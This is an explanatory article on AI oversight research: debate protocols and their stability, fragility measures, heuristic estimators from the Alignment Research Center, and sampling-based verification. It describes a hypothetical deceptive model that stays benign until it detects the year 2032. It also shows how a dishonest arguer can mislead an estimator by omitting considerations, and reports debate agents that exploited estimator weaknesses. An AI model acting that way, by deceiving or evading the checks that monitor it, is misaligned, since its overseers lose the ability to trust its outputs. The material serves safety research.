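Stability matters when Alice is honest and Bob is not. Suppose her true conclusion depends on 1,000 subclaims, all of them true. Bob assigns the conclusion a probability of 0% and each subclaim 99.9%, and says that exactly one subclaim is false. An honest Bob gave the same numbers in the factoring example. Alice is right that each probability is too low, but she gains only 0.001 from the oracle. If the stakes are set for $\rho = 2$, she has given up an opening reward of 0.25 and can't recover it. If they are set for $\rho = 1{,}000$, she can recover what she gave up, but her reward for a true answer shrinks to one millionth.

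So a fragile argument for a true claim may lose, but that doesn't make a false claim win. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe.

The guarantee holds on average, so some individual debates may still reward a false answer. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256 per debate, and one who is right 90% of the time earns at most $0.9/256 + \eta$. These bounds separate the two only if $\eta$ is less than 1/2,560, and this requirement multiplies the bound on Bob's size by more than six million.

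Bob must also respond well to Alice's current strategy, which in training means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The theory doesn't ensure that training achieves this. In experiments reported in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), agents instead settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information.

### An error in the first version

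The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of the preprint's definition of stability. That definition considered only errors smaller than some $\varepsilon$ in each of Bob's probabilities, whatever the answers to earlier subclaims, and required that these errors change the conclusion's probability by less than $\varepsilon/2$. In an illustration by Brown-Cohen and Irving, if Bob gives each subclaim 90%, he should give the main claim about 95%.

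This definition leaves out errors that depend on one another. Suppose a claim is true if most of its 99 subclaims are, and all 99 are true. If Bob gives each a 90% probability and treats them as independent, the claim is almost certain. But he can also say that there is an 80.2% chance that all 99 are true and a 19.8% chance that a random set of 50 is false. Each subclaim still has a probability of 90%, because

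$$0.198 \times \frac{50}{99} = 0.1,$$

but the claim now has a probability of only 80.2%. An error of 10 points in the subclaims has become an error of almost 20 points in the conclusion, when the definition promised at most 5.

Once errors can be linked, no step can have a $\rho$ below 1, because Bob can always take some set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion and say that they fail together. The July 2026 revision therefore counts only the overall probability of each subclaim, allows any dependence between errors, and lets $\rho$ exceed 1. The two theorems above are the corrected versions.

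### Stability from independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving also suggest a way to make arguments more stable, based on John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Alice replaces each judgement with a majority vote among several judgements that rest on independent evidence. If five judgements are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time.

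If all five come from the same faulty database, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Checking the pieces one by one won't reveal this, because each still has the expected error rate. A forum post from August 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out how little correlation does the damage. In general, $m$ votes whose errors have a correlation of $c$ are worth about

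$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.01, no number of votes is ever worth more than 100 independent ones.

This affects safety as well as usefulness. A debate about the majority votes can be sound and still give a wrong answer to the original question, because the votes settle that question only if the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell when this happens.

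A bias that all judges share is even harder to handle. One commenter on their post imagined people who always rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could word them to exploit the bias. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to do a check that people could in principle do in full. If people's judgements all lean the same way, the full check may already be wrong, and doing it faster will not correct it.

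### Letting Bob reject a fragile argument

The 2025 protocol penalizes fragile arguments indirectly, through the size of the stakes. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in which Bob can openly object that an argument is fragile. Alice answers the question, and at each level the debaters do the following.

1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply her answer to the current claim.
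2. Bob measures how sensitive the claim is to mistakes in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same measurement, and the debate continues on it.

At the bottom the judge puts the remaining claim to the oracle, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

For example, Alice might argue that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. She says 66 of 99 papers do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim, even if he knows nothing about the papers.

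If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, she could be wrong about just one of the 50, and checking one of them at random would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses unless the limit on sensitivity is 50 or more.

### Measuring fragility

The measure Bob uses is fractional block sensitivity. Take the rule $f$ that combines the subclaims and Alice's answers $z$. Call a set $B$ of subclaims sensitive if reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims reverses the result of $f$. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem:

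$$\rho = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_B \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \;\text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

The sums run over sensitive sets. One can think of $w_B$ as the weight a dishonest debater puts on hiding the flaw in set $B$, where the weights of all the sets containing a given subclaim can add up to at most 1. The larger the total weight this limit allows, the more thinly the debater can spread a flaw that decides the outcome.

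Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes how a checker should divide attention:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive set } B.$$

Each of the 66 supporting papers gets $t_i = 1/17$, and the others get 0. Every sensitive set includes at least 17 of the 66, so its $t_i$ sum to at least 1, and $\rho = 66/17$, or about 3.9. With many papers, of which exactly two thirds support the conclusion, a false claim means that at least one sixth of all the subclaims are lies, and those lies are among the two thirds. Then $\rho = (2/3)/(1/6) = 4$.

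| When the claim is true | Alice's answers about 99 subclaims | Fewest wrong answers that reverse the result | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subclaims are true | All 99 true | 1 | 99 |
| Most are true | 50 true | 1 | 50 |
| Most are true | 66 true | 17 | 3.9 |
| Most are true | All 99 true | 50 | 2.0 |
| At least one is true | Exactly one true | 1 | 1 |

The last row has a $\rho$ of 1 even though a single wrong answer reverses the result, because Bob knows exactly where that answer must be. An argument is fragile in this sense when it has a decisive flaw that could be in any of many places.

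This number equals the stability parameter of the corrected 2025 protocol. If Bob's error on each subclaim is at most $e$, the highest probability he can assign to a reversed result is $e$ times the maximum in the first program.

A machine verifier can check both sides of a dispute about whether an argument is fragile. One side can certify that the argument is acceptable by giving weights $t_i$ that meet the conditions and add up to no more than the limit, and the other can certify that it isn't by giving weights $w_B$ that add up to more than the limit. For votes, a simple formula gives the solution, but an arbitrary rule can have close to $2^q$ sensitive sets, so finding and checking the weights may be slow when $q$ is large.

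### How often Bob catches a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and her argument passes the fragility test. Let $B$ be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Correcting those answers would give the true result, which is the opposite of hers, so $B$ is a sensitive set and its weights $t_i$ add up to at least 1. Bob picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i$ divided by the sum of all the weights, which is at most $\rho$. Therefore

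$$\Pr[\text{Bob picks a false answer}] = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} t_i}{\sum_i t_i} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After $d$ levels she faces the oracle with a false answer, or has already lost, with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho} \times \frac{1}{\rho} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{\rho} = \rho^{-d}.$$

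With 99 subclaims per step and three levels, the full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves. If $\rho = 4$, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$ in each debate. An honest Alice who keeps her argument below the limit never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim. Running 293 debates gives a 99% chance of catching a false claim, and the judge answers one question in each.

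With 50 votes out of 99 at every step, the corresponding number is $50^3 = 125{,}000$. If every subclaim has to be true, it is 970,299, the same as the number of leaves.

The new guarantee is stronger than the 2025 one because it applies to each question separately, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the 2025 protocol requires Bob's estimates to fit the particular Alice he faces. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable as a result. Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim she introduces.

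### A limit for judges that can only ask

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do much better. To make the result as strong as possible, they merge the judge with an honest Bob, show this combined checker the whole tree of subclaims, and let it question Alice freely. They then count how many questions it must ask the oracle.

The argument compares two possible oracles. Alice's claim is true under the first. The second differs from it on a few leaves, just enough to make the claim false. A random process chooses these leaves. Starting at the top claim, it picks a sensitive set at random in proportion to the weights $w_B$, then does the same inside each subclaim of that set. If every step has sensitivity at least $\rho$, any given subclaim is in the chosen set with probability at most $1/\rho$, and any given leaf changes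 with probability at most $\rho^{-d}$.

Until the checker asks about a changed leaf, everything it sees is the same under both oracles. With $m$ questions, its chance of asking about one is at most $m\rho^{-d}$. To answer correctly with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$ under each oracle, it therefore needs

$$m \ge (1 - 2\alpha)\,\rho^{d}$$

questions. For 99% reliability with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that means at least 63. The protocol's 293 is larger by a constant factor but grows at the same rate.

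The count includes both Bob's questions and the judge's. In the earlier protocol where Bob names one wrong entry, the judge asks the oracle only once, but Bob has to go through the whole argument first. The bound also assumes that every leaf has a different question. If all 970,299 leaves had the same one, one answer would be enough for all of them. The bound applies to a given decomposition, so Alice may be able to reduce the number of questions by finding a less fragile argument for the same claim.

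### What this means for formal proofs

A formal proof is a conjunction, the most fragile kind of argument, because its conclusion has support only if every step is valid. Splitting it into small pieces doesn't make it less fragile, since the sensitivities multiply. A claim that depends on two subclaims has a sensitivity $\rho$ of only 2, but after 20 levels of such splits the total is $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, the number of assertions in the obfuscated argument from the logical recipe.

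A judge that could only ask an oracle whether each step is valid would therefore gain almost nothing from debate. To be 99% reliable on a proof with a million independent steps, the judge and Bob together would need to ask at least 980,000 questions, nearly as many as checking every step would take. A strict limit on fragility would be worse, because an honest debater with a valid proof would lose.

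A machine verifier is in a better position than a human judge because its rules are known. If it doesn't have time to check every step, it can use the encodings behind probabilistically checkable proofs. The lower bound doesn't apply to these encodings because they use the content of the rules, not just the verdicts. Li and colleagues find it implausible that such methods could work for human judgement.

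Irving wrote in the comments on the 2025 post that rewriting a problem in terms of polynomials always produces plenty of independent evidence, and therefore stability. The protocol excludes this trick by requiring that Alice can answer every subclaim, including those the rewriting creates. She can do this for a finished formal proof, but not for a physician's verdicts.

One debate could therefore have different rules for machine-checked steps and human judgements. Suppose a safety argument uses 10,000 lines of proof to connect 99 human judgements. Once a proof checker has accepted the lines, none of them can hide a flaw, so the argument's fragility depends only on how the conclusion relies on the 99 judgements. If the conclusion needs all 99, $\rho$ is 99. If it needs a majority and 66 are favourable, $\rho$ is about 4.

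### Barnes's objection

Barnes responded to the 2025 protocol in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of oversight. She called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading".

In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the 2020 examples, where the honest arguments could also depend on every step. She pointed out that the stability requirement rules out any argument where errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps.

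Jacob Pfau, a researcher in the discussion, suggested that the result should still be news to most people who knew about the obfuscated arguments problem, because they may not have realized that the problem affects only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it that way, and Irving agreed with her overall assessment. According to the post, the work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments.

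The objection largely survives the later results, though in a different form. The corrected definition now admits a fragile argument if the limit $\rho$ is high enough, but the number of debates grows as $\rho^d$. Barnes had remarked that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest, and $\rho^{-d}$ measures that speed. For the long conjunctions in the physics debates, exploring the tree is no faster than checking leaves at random.

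Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. One is that it may seldom arise, because most of what debaters know has a compact, stable argument. The honest side in the 2020 experiments may simply have argued badly. In a problem about an iceberg, for instance, a debater could argue separately from forces, from energy and from a similar experiment, so that a mistake in one argument would not ruin the whole case. But Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find. Christiano gave the example of a model that has learned to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated text. It may know what a sentence means without having a compact, stable argument for it.

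The other hope is a protocol that admits a long, fragile argument when the debaters would easily find a flaw in it if there were one. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true. Neither protocol uses that ability. Bob's random choice in the 2026 protocol depends only on the argument's structure. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

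Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether the proof uses another particular theorem, while the judge sees neither the book nor the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so a proof checker could not show which one is in the textbook. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence of those qualities would look like.

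## Replacing proofs with estimates that a machine can check

Some claims have neither a proof nor much independent evidence to support them, such as the claim that a neural network almost never does some dangerous thing. A proof would have to cover every input the network might receive, and a test on random inputs would probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion times. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano now runs, wants to settle such claims by estimation. A program would read arguments about the network and return a numerical estimate, which further arguments could change.

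An estimator program would be a machine verifier, because it would apply fixed rules to every step it reads. A sound proof checker is safe from a dishonest debater because no valid argument proves a false statement. An estimator is safe in the same way only if valid arguments can't mislead it.

### A default guess that arguments can change

Mathematicians often make good guesses about things they can't prove, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for rules behind this practice. They start with products. The average of $XY$ depends on how $X$ and $Y$ relate to each other, which may be very hard to work out. If nobody has noticed a relation, the natural guess is

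$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

and the probability that two events both happen is, by the same guess, the product of their probabilities. The presumption of independence is the rule of guessing this way until somebody gives a reason to think there is a relation. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated it earlier in almost the same form.

The rule can fail badly. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+1$ is prime" were independent, there would almost certainly be infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. But one of any two neighbours is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The calculation behind "almost certainly" accounted for chance but not for an overlooked relation between the two statements.

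A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and returns a number,

$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n),$$

as a best guess at $X$ in light of those arguments. A proof checker has no verdict until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator returns a default number even with no arguments. It takes a set because a single heuristic argument doesn't settle the matter. If Alice gives a reason to raise the number and Bob gives one to lower it, the estimator has to combine them.

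### Failures too rare to sample

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests could easily miss this failure, which would become far more likely once 2032 arrived. Christiano and his co-authors doubt that formal proof will rule out the failures that tests miss, because even simple properties of very small networks may have no proof that anyone can find.

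Knowing how a network works can help us estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that probability by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

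Now suppose that one trigger, such as a date in 2032, makes all three conditions hold together. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in a million. An arguer can report the three separate probabilities and omit the trigger without saying anything false. An estimator that assumes independence will then return $10^{-18}$, which is too low by a factor of a trillion.

### Counting twin primes below a million

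Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, show the same effect in numbers that anyone can check. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, each $x$ would start a pair with probability $1/(\ln x)^2$. Summing this over $x$ from 2 to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

But the two events are related. If $x$ is odd, so is $x+2$, so the chance that 2 divides neither of them is 1/2. Independence would make it $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$, so the estimate has to double. The number 3 divides neither of them only if $x$ leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. That has a chance of 1/3, whereas independence would make it $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$, so the estimate has to shrink to three quarters of its size. In general, an odd prime $p$ multiplies the estimate by

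$$\frac{1 - 2/p}{(1 - 1/p)^2},$$

which is 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7, and closer to 1 for larger primes.

| Corrections included | Estimated pairs | Error against the true count of 8,169 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,247 | 24% too low |
| 2 | 12,494 | 53% too high |
| 2 and 3 | 9,370 | 15% too high |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 | 8% too high |
| All primes | 8,248 | 1% too high |

Every correction is valid, but the first one makes the estimate worse. An arguer who wants a high number can present only that correction, while one who wants a low number can present the corrections for all the odd primes and omit the one for 2. The low estimate is then about 4,120, roughly half the true count. A machine could check every line of either argument without finding an error.

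### Omission in place of a false step

A judge with enough computing power can catch the false step in an obfuscated argument by checking every step. This protects a proof checker but not an estimator, because a selective argument can mislead an estimator through what it leaves out, even if every step it contains is true.

With twin primes, Bob can easily reply by adding the correction for 3. In other cases the honest side may suspect that an estimate is wrong but have no correction to add. Christiano and colleagues give an example from the history of Fermat's Last Theorem. If cubes were spread out at random, the equation $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ would almost certainly have solutions, though very few small ones. One would expect about three with numbers up to a million, but a search finds none. That would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the searcher has reason to suspect the estimate but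 can't explain why it would be wrong.

The missing consideration is a complicated formula that turns any solution into a larger one. It takes much more work to show that every large solution arises this way from a smaller one. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians needed a great deal of ingenuity to find this. Heuristic reasons were also hard to find for a pattern Chebyshev noticed in 1853: primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 slightly outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Christiano and his co-authors believe many decades passed before anyone recognized the heuristic reason.

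Chebyshev could have shown a judge his counts. But ARC wants its estimators to be mechanistic, which means that they derive an answer from the structure of a computation and never assume that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Suppose a network has $2^n$ possible inputs and the default estimate of its average output is 0. If the estimator runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it should answer $100/2^n$, whereas a statistician would say about 1. ARC is this strict because a deceptive network might behave well on exactly the cases that people examine. But it also means that an honest debater's strongest evidence of a missing consideration barely changes the estimate. A judge could run random tests alongside the estimator, but they are least informative about the rare failures that the estimator is meant to measure.

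### What a good estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues propose six properties for a good estimator:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- If somebody can prove that $X$ is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
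- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their estimates.

None of these stops an arguer from doubling the estimate of the twin prime count and then stopping. A rule that every valid argument must bring the estimate closer to the truth would prevent this, but no reasonable estimator could obey it. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, with no reason to favour either value. The default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ should raise the estimate to 1, but if $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$ and the proof has made the estimate worse.

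In 2022 nobody had an estimator with even the six properties. The best candidate, cumulant propagation, keeps track of averages, of covariances (which measure how two quantities vary together) and of similar measures for larger groups. It sets any it hasn't computed to zero. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have average 0 and variance 1, and an arguer reports that the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9 and that of $Y$ and $Z$ is also 0.9. With the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ set to zero, the estimated average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ is

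$$6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2,$$

although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which gives 0.42. For relations among larger groups of variables, the three authors knew no repair that avoided an exponential slowdown. An arguer who chooses which covariances to report could therefore push such an estimator to an impossible answer.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$ is the estimate of $Y$ from argument $\pi$, the simplest version is

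$$\mathbb{G}\big(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi) \;\big|\; \pi\big) = 0.$$

There are two stronger versions. Iterated estimation requires that the estimator's prediction of its estimate after further arguments equal its current estimate. Error orthogonality requires, roughly, that the estimator's errors be uncorrelated with its estimates.

The sum of $A$, $B$ and $C$ fits this principle. Before the estimator is given $A$, its estimate is 0, and $A$ is as likely to raise the estimate to 1 as to lower it to $-1$. But the principle covers only errors that are predictable from the information the estimator has been given, and an arguer who chooses what to reveal has more information. If the arguer reveals every term that is $+1$ and hides the rest, the estimate is 1.5 on average, although the true sum averages 0. With 1,000 terms, the estimate is about 500, while the true sum is rarely more than 100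 away from 0.

### Why a second debater does not fix it

Christiano and colleagues show that an opponent who reveals the negative terms can fail to correct the estimate, even if the opponent knows everything. A small version of their example has 3,000 numbers, of which 1,000 are $+2$ and 2,000 are $-1$, so the true sum is 0. The estimator treats each number as 0 until somebody reveals it. Alice reveals a $+2$ on each of her turns, and Bob reveals a $-1$ on each of his. After 500 turns each, the estimate is 500. After 1,000 turns each, it is 1,000, and Alice has no numbers left to reveal. Bob needs another 1,000 turns to bring the estimate back to 0, so the judge gets the right answer only after reading all 3,000 numbers.

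The original example is an infinite sum with shrinking terms. Its true value is finite, but the estimate grows without limit as the debate goes on. Proving bounds on the answer doesn't solve the problem. In another example, a quantity provably lies between $-1$ and 1, but an arguer can keep moving its estimate back and forth between those two values forever.

A judge could try to account for how the arguer chose the arguments. If Alice wanted the highest possible number, her not offering a stronger argument is evidence. But a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments, with no information about who selected them or why. Christiano and colleagues therefore advise caution about estimates based on arguments from untrusted sources.

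They suspect that these failures affect only badly behaved quantities. For ordinary ones, they want an estimator for which some argument $\pi$ leads to a reasonable value $\mu$ and keeps the estimate there, whatever anyone adds:

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall\, \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n\} \ni \pi : \quad \widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \approx \mu.$$

The correction that covers all primes at once seems to be such an argument for twin primes. A judge could turn this aim into a rule by accepting Alice's estimate only if Bob can't change it much with further valid arguments. The judge would then reject the doubled twin prime count as soon as Bob corrected for divisibility by 3. But the judge would accept the estimate for the cubes until Bob found the formula, which might take him longer than any debate. Bob now has to find a missing reason instead of a false step, which can be just as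 hard.

### Whether a missing reason must exist

Bob's search will fail if there is nothing to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, for instance, we would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. In February 2025, Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

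The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of $3n$ bits into another string of $3n$ bits in such a way that no two inputs give the same output. Call a circuit special if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs with that ending. If the circuit scrambles them at random, each output has the same ending with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance that the circuit is special is about

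$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 5$, this probability is already less than 1 in $10^{14}$. Some special circuits exist, such as the one that flips every bit, but its obvious structure explains the result.

Neyman conjectures that there is a fast program $V$ that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, such that every special circuit has some advice that makes $V$ accept, but 99% of random circuits have none. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, and every special circuit would have a short certificate. Because the conjecture requires only 99%, the advice can give a good reason to believe a claim without proving it.

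The conjecture also allows $V$ to accept false claims. Consider a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. By the same kind of calculation, it has about a $1/e$, or 37%, chance of being special. Since $V$ must accept every special circuit, Neyman expects that pointing out the untouched bits would have to be enough for $V$ to accept. But that observation is also true of the other 63% of such circuits, so $V$ would accept them too. And because the conjecture limits mistakes only among random circuits, it would allow $V$ to accept a circuit designed to fail on a single hidden input.

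Some readers doubted that every special circuit is special for a reason. Neyman replied to one proposed counterexample that, in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, those generated in the suggested way had very obvious structure. Hilton added that some coincidences need no explanation. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen by chance. The principle covers only coincidences that go well beyond this rate. Neyman wrote that if the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks have the kind of explanations it wants, and change direction.

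If the conjecture is true, it helps the honest debater only in part. Every special circuit would have a short explanation, but the conjecture doesn't limit the time needed to find one.

### Beating random tests on random networks

In 2025, ARC set a measurable target, the matching sampling principle. It holds that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator which, given a suitable short explanation of the network, is at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) went beyond this target for one type of network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network whose layers each multiply their input by a table of weights and apply a fixed function to each result.

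Their method is an improved form of cumulant propagation, and it never runs an input through the network.

1. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs, a bell curve for each.
2. From the weights of the first layer, it calculates the averages and covariances of that layer's outputs. It also calculates higher-order measures of how groups of outputs vary together. All of these are called cumulants.
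3. It ignores most cumulants above a chosen order, which extends the presumption of independence to larger groups.
4. It repeats this for each layer and returns the average at the last one.

In tests on random networks 256 units wide, the best versions outperformed random sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The researchers also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes that each layer's fixed function is a polynomial.

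The results on rare events bear more directly on safety. Wu and his co-authors used the method to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random tests. For events rarer than 1 in 5,695, random testing does worse than guessing zero. The method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative in the comparison until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

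All these networks had random weights, whereas the networks people want to use are trained. The researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than the usual method, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. Trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary remain open problems.

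### Taking the explanation from the training process

Besides choosing an unlucky network, an adversary could disguise one. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless against a network disguised in this way. ARC proposes running a second program alongside training, which would record each piece of structure as it forms and write the explanation for the estimator. This might take as long as the training itself.

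Under this plan, the explanation would instead come from a program that the developer runs, and nothing would push that program to leave things out. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) don't require the estimator to check the explanation, and they describe a case where it couldn't. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. The program that observed training can report this but has no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. If explanations had to be checkable, the estimator would take longer by a factor of the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), or a billion times longer for a network with a billion parameters. ARC doesn't expect that to be practical.

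The programme guards against selective arguments mainly by taking the explanation from a source that isn't trying to win. That suits a developer who controls the training process and can watch all of it. It does little to help a judge in a debate, where the arguments come from systems the judge has reason to distrust.

Even with a trustworthy source, somebody has to find the explanations. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely right. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than producing it by training, which he gives "less than 50-50" odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance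 of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

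## Whether sampling can settle claims about data and measurements

Whether a drug works depends on what happened to the patients who took it, which neither a proof checker nor an estimator can derive from rules. A machine verifier could look up every observation again, but that would take about as much work as doing the study itself. To save work, it has to check only a small share of the observations and still be safe from a prover who lies about the rest.

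A judge facing a single prover can't settle a claim by sampling if changing one answer in a million would change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues showed in July 2026 that the judge can do much better if the conclusion tolerates some wrong answers.

### How 459 checks can cover a million answers

A computation is robust, with parameter $\varepsilon$, if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a program queries the oracle a million times about hospital records, analyses the answers and outputs whether a drug helped. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a prover must falsify more than 10,000 answers to change the output.

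The protocol has four steps.

1. The prover runs the program, lists every question with the oracle's answer, and sends the verifier a short hash of the list.
2. The prover gives a succinct argument that it knows a list with this hash, and that the program produces the claimed result if it takes its answers from that list.
3. The verifier picks positions in the list at random. The prover reveals those entries, with evidence that they match the hash.
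4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

In the second step the program reads from a list and never calls the oracle, so the encodings that work for ordinary programs work here too. The hash fixes the list before the verifier chooses which positions to check, so the prover can't move false entries away from those positions.

If more than 1% of the answers are false, the chance that 459 random checks miss all of them is below

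$$(1 - 0.01)^{459} \approx 0.0099,$$

so the verifier catches the prover with a probability of at least 99%. The same 459 checks are enough for a list of a billion answers, because only the share of false answers matters. If a wrong result required 10% false answers, 44 checks would do. At 0.1%, the verifier would need 4,603.

If there are enough false answers to change a robust result, the verifier can easily find one by sampling at random, so it doesn't need an honest opponent to point them out. Chen and colleagues see this as the main advantage over debate, which assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them arguing for the truth.

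They also explain how a verifier can use just one oracle query when the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial $O$, even if the computation isn't robust. The prover writes its questions as values of a polynomial $G$ and the answers as values of a polynomial $F$, and commits to both. If every answer is right, $F(z) = O(G(z))$ for all $z$. If even one is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials that agree at only a few points, so the verifier tests the equation at one random $z$.

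### Where robustness comes from

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistaken answers would overturn may not be worth much. They also suggest creating robustness through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but they leave open how to turn that idea into a theorem.

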